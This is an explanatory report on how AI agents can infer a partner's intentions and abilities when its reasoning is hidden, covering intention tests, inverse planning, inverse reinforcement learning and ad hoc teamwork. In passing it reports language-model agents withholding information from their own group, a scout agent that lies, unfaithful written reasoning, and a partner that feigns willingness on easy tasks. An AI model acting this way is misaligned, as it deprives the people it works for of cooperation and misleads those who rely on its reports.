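# Inferring another AI system's intentions for cooperation when its reasoning is opaque

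## Intentions, abilities and the settings in which agents must judge them

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps and choose their own actions. Most current ones run on large language models. Agents increasingly have to work with agents built by other companies or acting for other users, and usually cannot see how those partners reach their decisions. Inferring a partner's intentions means working out, from whatever is visible, what the partner is trying to bring about.

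Suppose an agent preparing a report for its user asks another agent for a file of sales figures, and an hour later the file has not arrived. The second agent may lack permission to open the file, may have decided not to share it, may have conflicting orders from its own user, or may never have received the request. Each explanation calls for a different response. If the second agent lacks permission, the first should fix the permissions or find another source. If the second agent is unwilling, the first can offer something in return or stop relying on it. If their orders conflict, the first should refer the conflict to the people who gave them. If the request was lost, the first only needs to send it again. An agent that misjudges the cause may keep sending useless reminders to a partner that lacks permission, or stop working with a willing partner that never saw the request.

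Agents do not always answer such requests. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of the same language model in a shared environment where each needed pieces of information that the others held. Senders lost nothing by sharing a piece and kept their own copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. When all ten ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, only about 45% of requests brought a truthful reply. The study separates cooperation failures, in which agents withhold information or delay sending it, from competence failures, in which agents fail to use the opportunities they have. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with incompatible instructions for the same piece of software quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

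### Agents, policies and competence

In this report, an agent is a system that chooses actions and would choose differently if its surroundings changed in relevant ways. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions based on what it has observed. A policy can be as simple as "send any file a colleague asks for" or as complicated as the behaviour of a language model with a long set of instructions.

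A reward function assigns a number to the state of the world and the actions taken in it. Developers use reward functions to train and score agents. When several agents interact, each may have its own reward function, and an agent often cannot see either its partner's reward function or its partner's reasoning.

Competence is how reliably an agent achieves what it is trying to achieve, so judging it requires an assumption about the agent's intention. A partner that tries to send ten files and delivers nine is fairly competent. A partner that delivers none may be very bad at sending files, or it may be successfully withholding them.

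### What it means to act with an intention

An intention is the outcome an agent acts to bring about, as distinct from side effects and mistakes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a causal test. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to lead to that outcome too.

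In the simplest example, Alice waters her plants. She would not want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. A second example separates intention from side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intended the payout but not the loss of the car, even though he knew the car would burn.

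The test also gives the correct result when an agent fails. A robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it, and the patient dies. A guarantee that the patient would also die without surgery gives the robot no reason to prefer withholding it, so the robot did not intend the death. This is the important case for an agent judging a partner, because a bad result alone does not show a bad aim.

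The formal version compares two expected values. Write π for the policy the agent follows, π′ for another policy it could have followed, U for its utility (how good things are by its own lights) and Y for a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the values it takes under π]

and if no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. Y may contain several outcomes because an agent can have several reasons, none of them enough alone: someone may give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep the money if only one of these applied. The requirement that Y be as small as possible keeps out incidental results, such as a place on the charity's mailing list. The full definition also holds an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice was meant to produce it, so that luck does not count as intention.

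The inequality depends on the agent's beliefs and utility, which an outsider cannot see, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An observer holds the outcome fixed in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for the original policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree when the agent would choose the best available policy under every such intervention and favours one policy over another only when it gains by doing so. Because the second definition describes intention by how behaviour would change, it can apply to software without anyone having to settle whether the system has experiences or wants anything in the human sense.

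An experiment in CoinRun, a simple video game, illustrates the test. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, so the coin was not its reason for running right, even though the agent was rewarded for collecting it. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course. A reward function is therefore weak evidence of intention, even for someone who can read it.

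The same reasoning applies to the missing file. A partner busy with another job will turn to the request once someone else finishes that job. A partner withholding the figures from the asking agent will not do so even then, but it loses its reason to withhold them if the asking agent could not receive them anyway. A partner without permission cannot send the file under either change.

This test has limits. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence told the model what the text was about, or shifted it from being helpful towards avoiding harm. In either case, the intervention changed more than the outcome it was supposed to hold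 fixed. The test works only if the observer's understanding of cause and effect matches the agent's, and if the observer can intervene at all. An agent waiting for a file can seldom intervene. It mostly sees a single course of events, which usually fits several combinations of ability and aim.

### Shared and divided interests

How much a partner's intentions matter depends on whether it could gain by letting the other side down. Game theory describes such situations with four elements: the players, the strategies open to them, the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies, and the information each has. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses these elements to organise the research on language-model agents.

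In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward. In a standard example from *Game Theory Week 1*, course material by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, two players each choose left or right. Both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they do not. Neither can gain at the other's expense, and the only difficulty is choosing the same side when both sides are equally good.

In a mixed-motive game the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Hao and colleagues write agent i's payoff in such a game as

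uᵢ = αᵢ × (private payoff) + (1 − αᵢ) × (shared payoff)

where αᵢ lies between 0 and 1. With αᵢ at 0 for everyone, this is a common-payoff game. As αᵢ rises, agent i has more reason to put its own result first. Games of pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, leave nothing to cooperate about, but they are uncommon. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), there are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four results, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

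Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define miscoordination as a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal, and conflict as a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. They add that some risks come from agents' general incompetence and have little to do with their objectives. Even agents that both want to cooperate can disagree about how. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues point out that a mixed-motive situation may have several cooperative outcomes, with each agent preferring a different one, and they show that independently trained agents have difficulty in such situations.

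The type of game is not a reliable guide to a partner's intentions, so it is risky to assume that a missing file in a common-payoff game can only mean inability or confusion. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, the instructions gave every agent the same goal, but each agent's own score depended only on the tasks it submitted itself, and several models withheld information that would have helped the group. An agent may therefore know its partner's instructions without knowing what the partner is trying to achieve.

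### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, give the conventional payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

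A player scores more by defecting whatever its partner does: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. But two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since it averages 2.5 points a round.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative player has no way to gain by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that in the iterated version, where the game is repeated, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Past moves also become evidence about future ones.

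Tit-for-tat is the simplest well-known strategy for the repeated game. It cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to enter programs in a computer tournament. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Two players would score 600 points each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they always defected. Tit-for-tat averaged 504, the highest of any entry, and it won again in a second tournament with 63 programs. Axelrod credited its success partly to how easily other players could work out what it would do.

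Tit-for-tat's victory depended on how Axelrod ran the contest. It can never outscore the player it faces, so ranking programs by pairings won instead of total points puts it last. Rapoport and colleagues also replayed the first tournament in two stages, with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time and another program won 30%. Tit-for-tat remains useful as a reference point. It responds only to its partner's last move, without inferring why the partner made it.

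### What one agent can observe about another

An agent that does try to find out why can use five kinds of evidence. The most basic is the partner's actions, such as which files it opened, which tasks it finished and whether it cooperated in the last round.

Agents can also judge a partner by its messages. A2A, a protocol that Google released in 2025 for delegating work between agents, gives every task a state. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists states including working, failed, rejected and waiting for input. These fit the case of the missing file well, but the partner reports the state itself, so one that does not want to help can report a failure or leave the task at "working". A message is more useful when the recipient can check it against something else. Anthropic had agents make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so sooner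 or later a lie contradicted an honest report.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, but partners may not see this text even when developers do. The text may not reveal a model's intentions either. Yadav and colleagues, who analysed thousands of such private notes, caution that the reasoning may justify a choice without having produced it.

Code and identity can show what kind of system the partner is. An A2A agent publishes a card that states its name, provider and skills and says how to reach it. The card is useful for finding a partner but reveals far less than the agent's source code would. The last kind of evidence is a track record, and this is weaker for agents than for people. Anthropic observes that agents arrive with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

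An opaque agent is one whose internal reasoning others cannot inspect, or cannot trust when they see it. Often the reasoning is hidden, as in A2A, where, according to Ghumare, the agent that delegates a task cannot see the other's model, memory, tools or plan. Reasoning can also be visible but unreadable. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* mentions hard-to-interpret languages that machines may develop among themselves. Or the reasoning may be readable but unreliable, like a written explanation that had no part in the decision.

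### Three research traditions

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent that can collaborate with unfamiliar teammates without joint training or an agreed protocol. Many of its methods start from a set of types, each a hypothesis about how a teammate behaves, and revise the probability of each type as the teammate acts (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*).

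Zero-shot coordination is the special case in which every agent receives the same reward. Researchers test an agent by pairing it with partners from a separate training run, so it has had no chance to learn their habits.

Opponent shaping deals with partners that are learning, often in mixed-motive games. A shaping agent considers how its actions will affect both the partner's immediate response and what the partner learns to do later.

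## Why actions alone do not separate ability from aim

An agent that cannot read its partner's reasoning can still watch what the partner does and infer its goals, as people often do with each other. Someone who sees a colleague open the door to the stairs assumes that the colleague wants to reach another floor. That conclusion assumes an ability, knowing where the door leads, which a new employee may lack and so may open the same door while looking for the toilets.

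### Inverse planning

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned this everyday inference into a calculation. Inverse planning works back from an agent's actions to the goal those actions were planned to reach.

The observer begins with a model of the situation: what states the world can be in, what the agent can do, and what each action costs and leads to. For every goal the agent might have, the observer works out how good each action would be. Write Q(s,a) for the value, given that goal, of taking action a in state s. The observer then assumes that the agent picks better actions more often, though not always:

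P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Finally, the observer applies Bayes' rule, which combines these probabilities with the prior, meaning how likely each goal seemed beforehand:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

A goal becomes more probable if an agent with that goal would have been likely to act as this one did.

The number β is the competence the observer assumes. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random and the observer can learn nothing about its goal from its actions. As β rises, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action.

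The observer's conclusion can depend on the choice of β. Suppose a partner can either send a file or not. If it wants to help, sending is worth one point more to it than not sending. If it wants to withhold the file, sending is worth one point less. The observer initially considers the two aims equally likely, and no file arrives. With β = 0.5, the probability that the partner is withholding the file rises from 50% to 62%. With β = 2 it rises to 88%, and with β = 5 to more than 99%. An observer who sets β too high overrates the partner's competence and will see bad intentions in ordinary mistakes, while setting it too low will lead the observer to excuse deliberate obstruction.

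We cannot determine β from behaviour alone either, because β and Q appear in the formula only as a product. A partner that cares little about sending the file but chooses carefully can behave exactly like one that cares a lot but chooses carelessly.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. When a dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. The calculation predicted their ratings closely.

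In another experiment, participants watched dots make detours on the way to a goal, then predicted the next path. A model that allowed only one fixed goal treated every detour as noise, and its predictions did not correlate with the participants' answers (−0.03). A model that also allowed a stop along the way reached a correlation of 0.96. An observer who does not consider the true goal will mistake purposeful behaviour for incompetence.

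These participants had information that an agent facing an unfamiliar partner may lack. The researchers told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, that each was moving towards a goal and that none could pass through walls. In their calculation, the researchers also assumed that the aliens knew the whole maze. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to situations with several agents, where one may aim to help or hinder another.

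### A partner that fails to help

The observer can treat ability as another unknown in the calculation by using a separate hypothesis for each combination of aim and ability, much as ad hoc teamwork methods do for each type of teammate. The table gives an example in which an agent has asked a partner for help with a hard task. The priors and chances of failure are invented.

| | Willing and able | Willing but unable | Unwilling |
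|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of failing to help on a hard task | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Chance of failing to help on an easy task | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **After one failure on a hard task** | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| **After a second failure on a hard task** | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| **After one hard failure, then success on an easy task** | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| **After one hard failure, then failure on an easy task** | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

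Multiplying each prior by the chance of failure gives 0.03, 0.15 and 0.095, which add up to 0.275. Dividing each number by that total gives the first result of 0.11, 0.55 and 0.35 (the sum is slightly over 1 because of rounding). At this point the partner is probably willing but unable.

After a second failure on a hard task, unwillingness becomes the most likely explanation, but only by a small margin. An unwilling partner is 1.9 times as likely to fail a hard task as a partner that is willing but unable, so each failure multiplies the odds of unwillingness over inability by 1.9. On an easy task the factor is 19. One failure on an easy task is therefore as strong evidence of unwillingness as four or five failures on hard ones, and one success on an easy task is equally strong evidence that the partner is willing.

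A well-chosen test is therefore more informative than further evidence of the same kind. If an agent asks another for a restricted file and doesn't receive it, the agent learns more by asking for a similar file that anyone can open than by repeating the request.

The easy task tests willingness only if an unwilling partner would also refuse it. A partner that wants to hide its unwillingness might do every easy job and fail only when the help matters. If such a partner succeeds on easy tasks 95% of the time, its success leaves the probability of unwillingness almost unchanged, at 0.34.

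The calculation also treats the two hard-task failures as independent. If the partner failed the first time because it lacks permission to open a file, it will certainly fail again on the same file. Changing the chance of the second failure from 0.50 to 1 makes "willing but unable" the more likely explanation, at 0.62 compared with 0.37 for "unwilling".

### Why more observation does not settle the matter

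The example works because the chances of failure are given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent cannot also learn these from its partner's behaviour without further assumptions, however long it watches.

An agent can be modeled as a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. Suppose an observer knows the agent's policy π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that have not yet come up. The observer then looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy, so that p(R) = π.

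There are always many such pairs. Any reward function at all will fit, because it can go with a planner that ignores rewards and produces π regardless. Two other pairs matter more here. Let R give one point for each action the agent in fact takes and nothing for any other. A perfect planner with reward R then produces the policy. So does a perfectly bad planner, which always takes the worst available action, with reward −R. More generally, if −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, then

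(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A partner that never sends a file may be an expert at withholding it, or it may want to send the file but pick the worst possible action every time. Its future actions will not show which explanation is right, because both explanations predict the same actions.

When several explanations fit the evidence, people often prefer the simplest. Baker and colleagues use this principle to decide whether a detour shows an extra goal or only a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not help when the planner is also unknown. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner p and the reward function R. Changing these to −p and −R adds almost nothing to that length, so the two opposite accounts of the agent are about equally simple.

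The extreme pairs may even be simpler than the truth. Each needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, and no pair can be much shorter than that, because every pair generates the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's result assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as negation are short to write. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person would take more information, because it would have to describe each bias and its strength.

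In one published example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations. If Alice were a program, an observer could tell from the code whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided that the variables meant what their names suggest. An observer does not have this option with an opaque partner.

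### What assumptions about competence restore

A real partner is unlikely to be a perfectly bad planner. Choosing the worst action every time takes as much skill as choosing the best one, and developers do not train agents to defeat their own goals. An observer can rule out this possibility just by assuming that agents pursue their goals better than chance (β > 0 in the formula). Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share assumptions about what roughly sensible behaviour looks like.

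An observer who correctly assumes how competent an agent is can infer much about its aim. Researchers call inferring a reward function from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and correctly assumes that the agent follows the exp(βQ) rule. Every reward function that fits the policy then ranks all possible policies in the same order as the agent's true reward function does.

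An observer who assumes the agent chooses perfectly can learn less about what it wants, because perfect choices show only which option the agent likes best. An agent that sometimes takes its second choice and seldom its third also reveals how it ranks the others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that inference assuming perfect choice is not robust to even slight errors in that assumption, whereas inference using the exp(βQ) rule is robust to many kinds of error.

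One of these is an error in β. If the observer knows the whole policy, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not their order. This does not help an observer who has seen only a single missing file, because β then determines how much that one failure counts.

Other mistakes can do more damage. Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny error about how much the agent values future rewards, or about what its actions lead to, can produce an inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst-case result, which shows that errors this large occur for some reward functions but not that they occur for most.

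Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they find conditions under which that error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of behaviour. If those conditions hold, better models of an agent's competence reliably give better estimates of its goals. Skalse and Abate question both the conditions and the use of numerical distance between reward functions to measure error. If R and −R are both scaled down far enough, the distance between them becomes very small, but they still reward opposite behaviour.

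In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave simulated agents known goals and biases, then tried to recover the goals from the agents' behaviour. In one small grid world, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it did not plan far enough ahead to take account of a larger one. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent but a little noisy would mistake its limited ability for evidence about its aim, and wrongly conclude that it valued the two rewards about equally.

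An observer who treated a biased agent as merely noisy sometimes inferred its aims less accurately than one who ignored its behaviour and kept the prior. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength did much better.

An agent's preferences can be easier to infer when its abilities are limited, if the observer understands the limitation. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible sets of preferences. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it acted much the same whatever its preferences were, so the observer learned almost nothing about them. When it planned only three steps ahead, its actions depended more on its preferences, and the observer gained about half of the information needed to identify them.

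An agent judging a partner should therefore consider specific limitations, such as a missing permission or a lost message, rather than only allow for error in general. A short list of hypotheses also helps. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their worst cases, as long as the true function is not excluded. The three hypotheses in the table restrict the possibilities in this way, but they leave out a partner that never received the request, so an agent using them would have to count a lost message as inability or refusal.

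A model of competence might also be learned from data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour and the reward function in two separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Skalse and Abate do not expect any model of human behaviour to be entirely free of error.

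### Recognising strategies from play

Another approach is to identify which known strategy an agent's moves most resemble, without inferring its goals. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* with language models playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They used four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

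The researchers generated games played by programs that followed these strategies, and trained classifiers to identify the strategy from the moves. They then added execution noise, replacing 5% of the intended moves with others. The best classifier, a neural network that processes the moves in order, still identified the right strategy about 94% of the time. When they applied it to the language models' games, they kept only those in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9.

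The labels differed among the models, all released in 2024. Win-stay-lose-shift accounted for 46.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B and 34.1% of those for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was always cooperate, at 31.7%. No label clearly dominated for Mistral Large.

The study reports some of these results inconsistently. Its conclusion describes Llama as often defecting in every round, which does not match the 46.5% figure. According to the main text, constant defection was most common with Arabic prompts, followed by Vietnamese. According to an appendix, it was most common with English prompts, and Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation. The differences between models and languages are therefore less reliable than the classifier's accuracy suggests.

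That accuracy also applies only to programs that follow one of the four strategies, and a language model may follow none of them. Ten rounds may also be too few to tell the strategies apart. Against a partner that always cooperates, three of them (always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift) make the same ten moves. Huynh and colleagues gave each game every label that fitted its moves, so one game could count towards several strategies.

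A correct label describes an agent's policy, and several intentions can produce the same policy. An agent may cooperate in every round because it wants a high joint score, because it is following instructions to be cooperative, or because it has not noticed that it could score higher by defecting. The label can still be useful, since an agent that knows its partner is playing tit-for-tat can expect cooperation in return for cooperation, whatever the partner's reasons.

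In another part of the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned towards defection when it played in Vietnamese with all payoffs cut to a tenth. Huynh and colleagues suspect that it misread the payoffs and maximised penalties it was supposed to minimise. A classifier that receives only the moves cannot distinguish such confusion from selfishness.

Huynh and colleagues use the term "behavioural intention" for a rule that maps past moves to the next one, and they state that the models' behaviour "does not reflect genuine intentions or internal goals". Their experiment does not show whether it does. Testing this would require changing what the agent stands to achieve, as in the test Ward and colleagues proposed.

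*Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "intention" still more loosely. In its game, six language-model players each receive a secret word, and the "spy" is the one whose word differs from the rest. The players' "intentions" are their roles as spy or citizen. No player knows its own role at the start, so the role cannot be something the player is trying to bring about.

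We would learn more about an agent's aim by changing the payoffs than by labelling its moves. Huynh and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, so defection remained the better choice in each round. Suppose instead that cooperating gave a player a higher payoff than defecting, whatever its partner did. An agent that had defected to raise its own score would now cooperate, while one that had defected to lower its partner's score would have no reason to stop.

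## Working with an unknown teammate on a shared task

Judging a partner is much easier if an agent can assume that the partner wants the same result. Research on ad hoc teamwork makes this assumption. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed ad hoc teamwork as a challenge to other researchers and limited it to tasks to which every team member can contribute. The agent can therefore assume that a teammate has useful skills and is trying to help, but it still has to find out how the teammate goes about the task.

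Mirsky and colleagues illustrate the assumptions with a football match among strangers. A newcomer has had no chance to train with the others or agree on positions. It cannot change how they play, although its own moves will affect what they do. Every player wants the team to win and may also have personal goals that do not conflict with winning, such as earning a bonus for scoring. Under these assumptions, if a forward dribbles when a pass looks better, the newcomer should conclude that he saw a chance to score, even if he seems to be playing for himself.

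AI agents with the same assignment do not always meet this standard. Yadav and colleagues found that several models withheld information from their own group.

### Beliefs about types

A type-based agent treats each type as a complete policy that the teammate might follow. An expert can write these policies by hand, or a developer can train a varied population of agents on the task and use their policies. After each of the teammate's actions, the agent updates the types' probabilities by Bayes' rule:

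P(θ | history, a) ∝ P(θ | history) × π_θ(a | s)

Here θ is a type, π_θ is its policy, and a is the action the teammate took in situation s. The calculation has the same form as inverse planning but contains no goal, because a type only has to specify what the teammate would do.

Suppose an agent shares a list of jobs with an unknown teammate. The teammate may be an "in-order" type, which takes the top job 90% of the time, or a "short-jobs" type, which takes the top job only 30% of the time. The agent considers them equally likely at first. When it sees the teammate take the top job, the probability of the in-order type rises to 75%. If the teammate takes the top job again, it rises to 90%.

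The agent has to choose its own actions before it is certain. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, a method that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced in 2013, weighs each action by how well it would work with every type:

value of action b = Σ_θ P(θ | history) × Q_θ(s, b)

Q_θ(s, b) is the total reward the agent can expect from its own action b if the teammate is of type θ. The method is named after the economist John Harsanyi, who analysed games in which players have hidden types, and the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation calculates an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to.

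Suppose the list includes an urgent job, which an in-order teammate will do in time but a short-jobs teammate will not. If the agent leaves this job and the teammate does it, the team gains one point, because the agent has time for something else. If neither does it, the team loses ten points. If the agent does it, the team's score doesn't change. After seeing the teammate take the top job once, the agent can expect 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75 points from leaving the urgent job, so it should do the job itself. Leaving it becomes the better choice only after the teammate has taken the top job three times in a row.

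An agent that responds only to the most likely type of teammate would leave the urgent job after the first observation. PLASTIC, a framework by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017), can work like this. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) reports that PLASTIC updates the probability of each model from the teammates' actions, then uses a policy trained in advance for the most likely one. Barrett and colleagues took some of their types from programs that many students wrote for an assignment.

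One version, PLASTIC-Policy, compares the current teammates directly with teams it has met before. For each earlier team, it finds the stored moment most similar to the present one and checks whether what followed was similar in both cases. Mirsky and colleagues explain that ready-made policies work better than planning when a task has very many possible situations. Planning with separate types works better when familiar kinds of teammates appear in a new combination, because the agent can reason about each teammate individually.

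### When the true teammate is not in the set

Bayes' rule only divides probability among the teammate types the agent considers. If none of them is right, the agent can become almost certain of a wrong one.

Suppose the teammate serves whichever customer has waited longest, and that customer's job is at the top of the shared list half the time. After 40 choices, 20 of which were the top job, the agent will consider the short-jobs type about 23 million times as likely as the in-order type. Yet a real short-jobs teammate would take the top job 20 or more times in only about 1 of every 160 runs of 40 choices.

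Odds of 23 million to one mean only that the short-jobs type fits the teammate's actions better than the in-order type does. To check whether it fits them well, the agent can work out the range of behavior that would be likely from a teammate of that type and see whether the real actions fall outside it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy later developed a statistical test of this kind that an agent can run during the interaction.

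If the test rejects a type, the agent knows that its model is wrong but not which model is right. It could add more types, ask the teammate, or choose an action that is safe with any teammate. In the example, if the agent does the urgent job itself, the team scores at most one point less than it would with the best choice.

An agent can also reject a type too easily. If a type gives an action zero probability and the teammate takes that action once by accident, the type's probability falls to zero and no later evidence can raise it. Giving every action at least a small probability under every type prevents this and allows for execution noise.

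### Identifying the task as well as the teammate

The agent in these examples knows the task and sees everything the teammate does. Ribeiro and colleagues remove both advantages. An agent using their algorithm, ATPO, never observes its teammate's actions, the full state of the environment or any reward. In one simulation, a robot helps a human secure an abandoned power plant and must work out from its limited observations whether the human is exploring the rooms or cleaning up toxic waste.

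ATPO has a library of models, each combining a possible task with a possible policy for the teammate. Under each model, it keeps a running estimate of the state of the environment, which it cannot see directly. A model becomes more probable if it gave a high probability to what the agent observed next. ATPO then follows each model's best policy in proportion to the model's probability. With the shared list of jobs, an agent using this rule would have a 75% chance of leaving the urgent job to its teammate after the first observation.

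Ribeiro and colleagues ran ATPO 32 times in each of 11 simulated environments. On average, the correct model became the most probable after 5 steps. Its probability reached about 70% after 10 steps and about 90% after 20. In a grid world where the agents had to reach unknown destinations, ATPO scored 86.5. An agent that knew the correct model from the start scored 93.4, and one that picked a model at random at every step scored 39.9.

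These results are better evidence that ATPO can recognise tasks than that it can recognise teammates. In eight of the 11 environments, only the task varied. In the two where only the teammate varied, picking models at random worked about as well as ATPO. Random picking scored 81.3 and ATPO 86.4 in a pursuit game, and random picking scored 27.9 and ATPO 25.3 in the cooking game Overcooked. Task and teammate both varied in only one environment, a version of the pursuit game with eight models, where ATPO scored 82.7 and random picking 35.3.

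Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO only with libraries that contained the correct model. Its performance declined slightly when they enlarged the grid-world library from 2 models to 32.

### Learned descriptions of teammates

Listing types of teammate in advance may be impractical when teammates can differ in many ways. A neural network can instead learn to summarise a teammate's behaviour as a vector, or list of numbers. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for teams in which one developer controls several agents and other developers control the rest, such as robots from two companies lifting boxes together in a warehouse.

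The problem changes when a developer controls more than one agent on the team. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The developer controls two of the agents, and the third chooses 1 a third of the time. If the developer's agents follow the same policy and choose independently, the team wins at most 4/9 of the time. If one of them always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins 2/3 of the time. Using copies of an agent that works well with strangers when it is the only one the developer controls may therefore waste the chance to divide up roles.

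POAM, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues, uses an encoder network to turn an agent's own past observations and actions into a vector. During training, a second network uses this vector to predict what the other agents see and do, and the encoder learns to include information that improves the prediction. The agent's policy uses the vector as input, so the agent can respond differently to different teammates without a list of teammate types.

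The researchers trained POAM with teammates produced by five learning algorithms, on a predator-prey task and four battles in the video game StarCraft II. Its predictions became more accurate during an episode on the two tasks where the researchers examined them. POAM ended with higher scores than every comparison method on three of the five tasks. On the other two, a version with no teammate modelling caught up after enough training. On the same three tasks, POAM also scored significantly higher than this version when both were paired with unfamiliar teammates.

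The unfamiliar teammates came from the same five algorithms as the training partners, but with different random starting points. Teams from different starting points developed incompatible conventions, but an agent from another developer could differ from the training partners much more than these teammates did.

An agent may not always need to model its teammates explicitly. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) introduces a transformer that outperformed POAM in StarCraft without a separate training objective for predicting teammates.

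A developer may also have records of earlier teamwork but no way to practise with the other agents. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork via Offline Goal-Based Decision Transformers*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use such records to train a system called TAGET. It repeatedly predicts how much reward the team can still earn and which intermediate goal the agent should pursue, and these predictions change with the teammates' behaviour. TAGET significantly outperformed earlier methods of learning ad hoc teamwork from recorded data.

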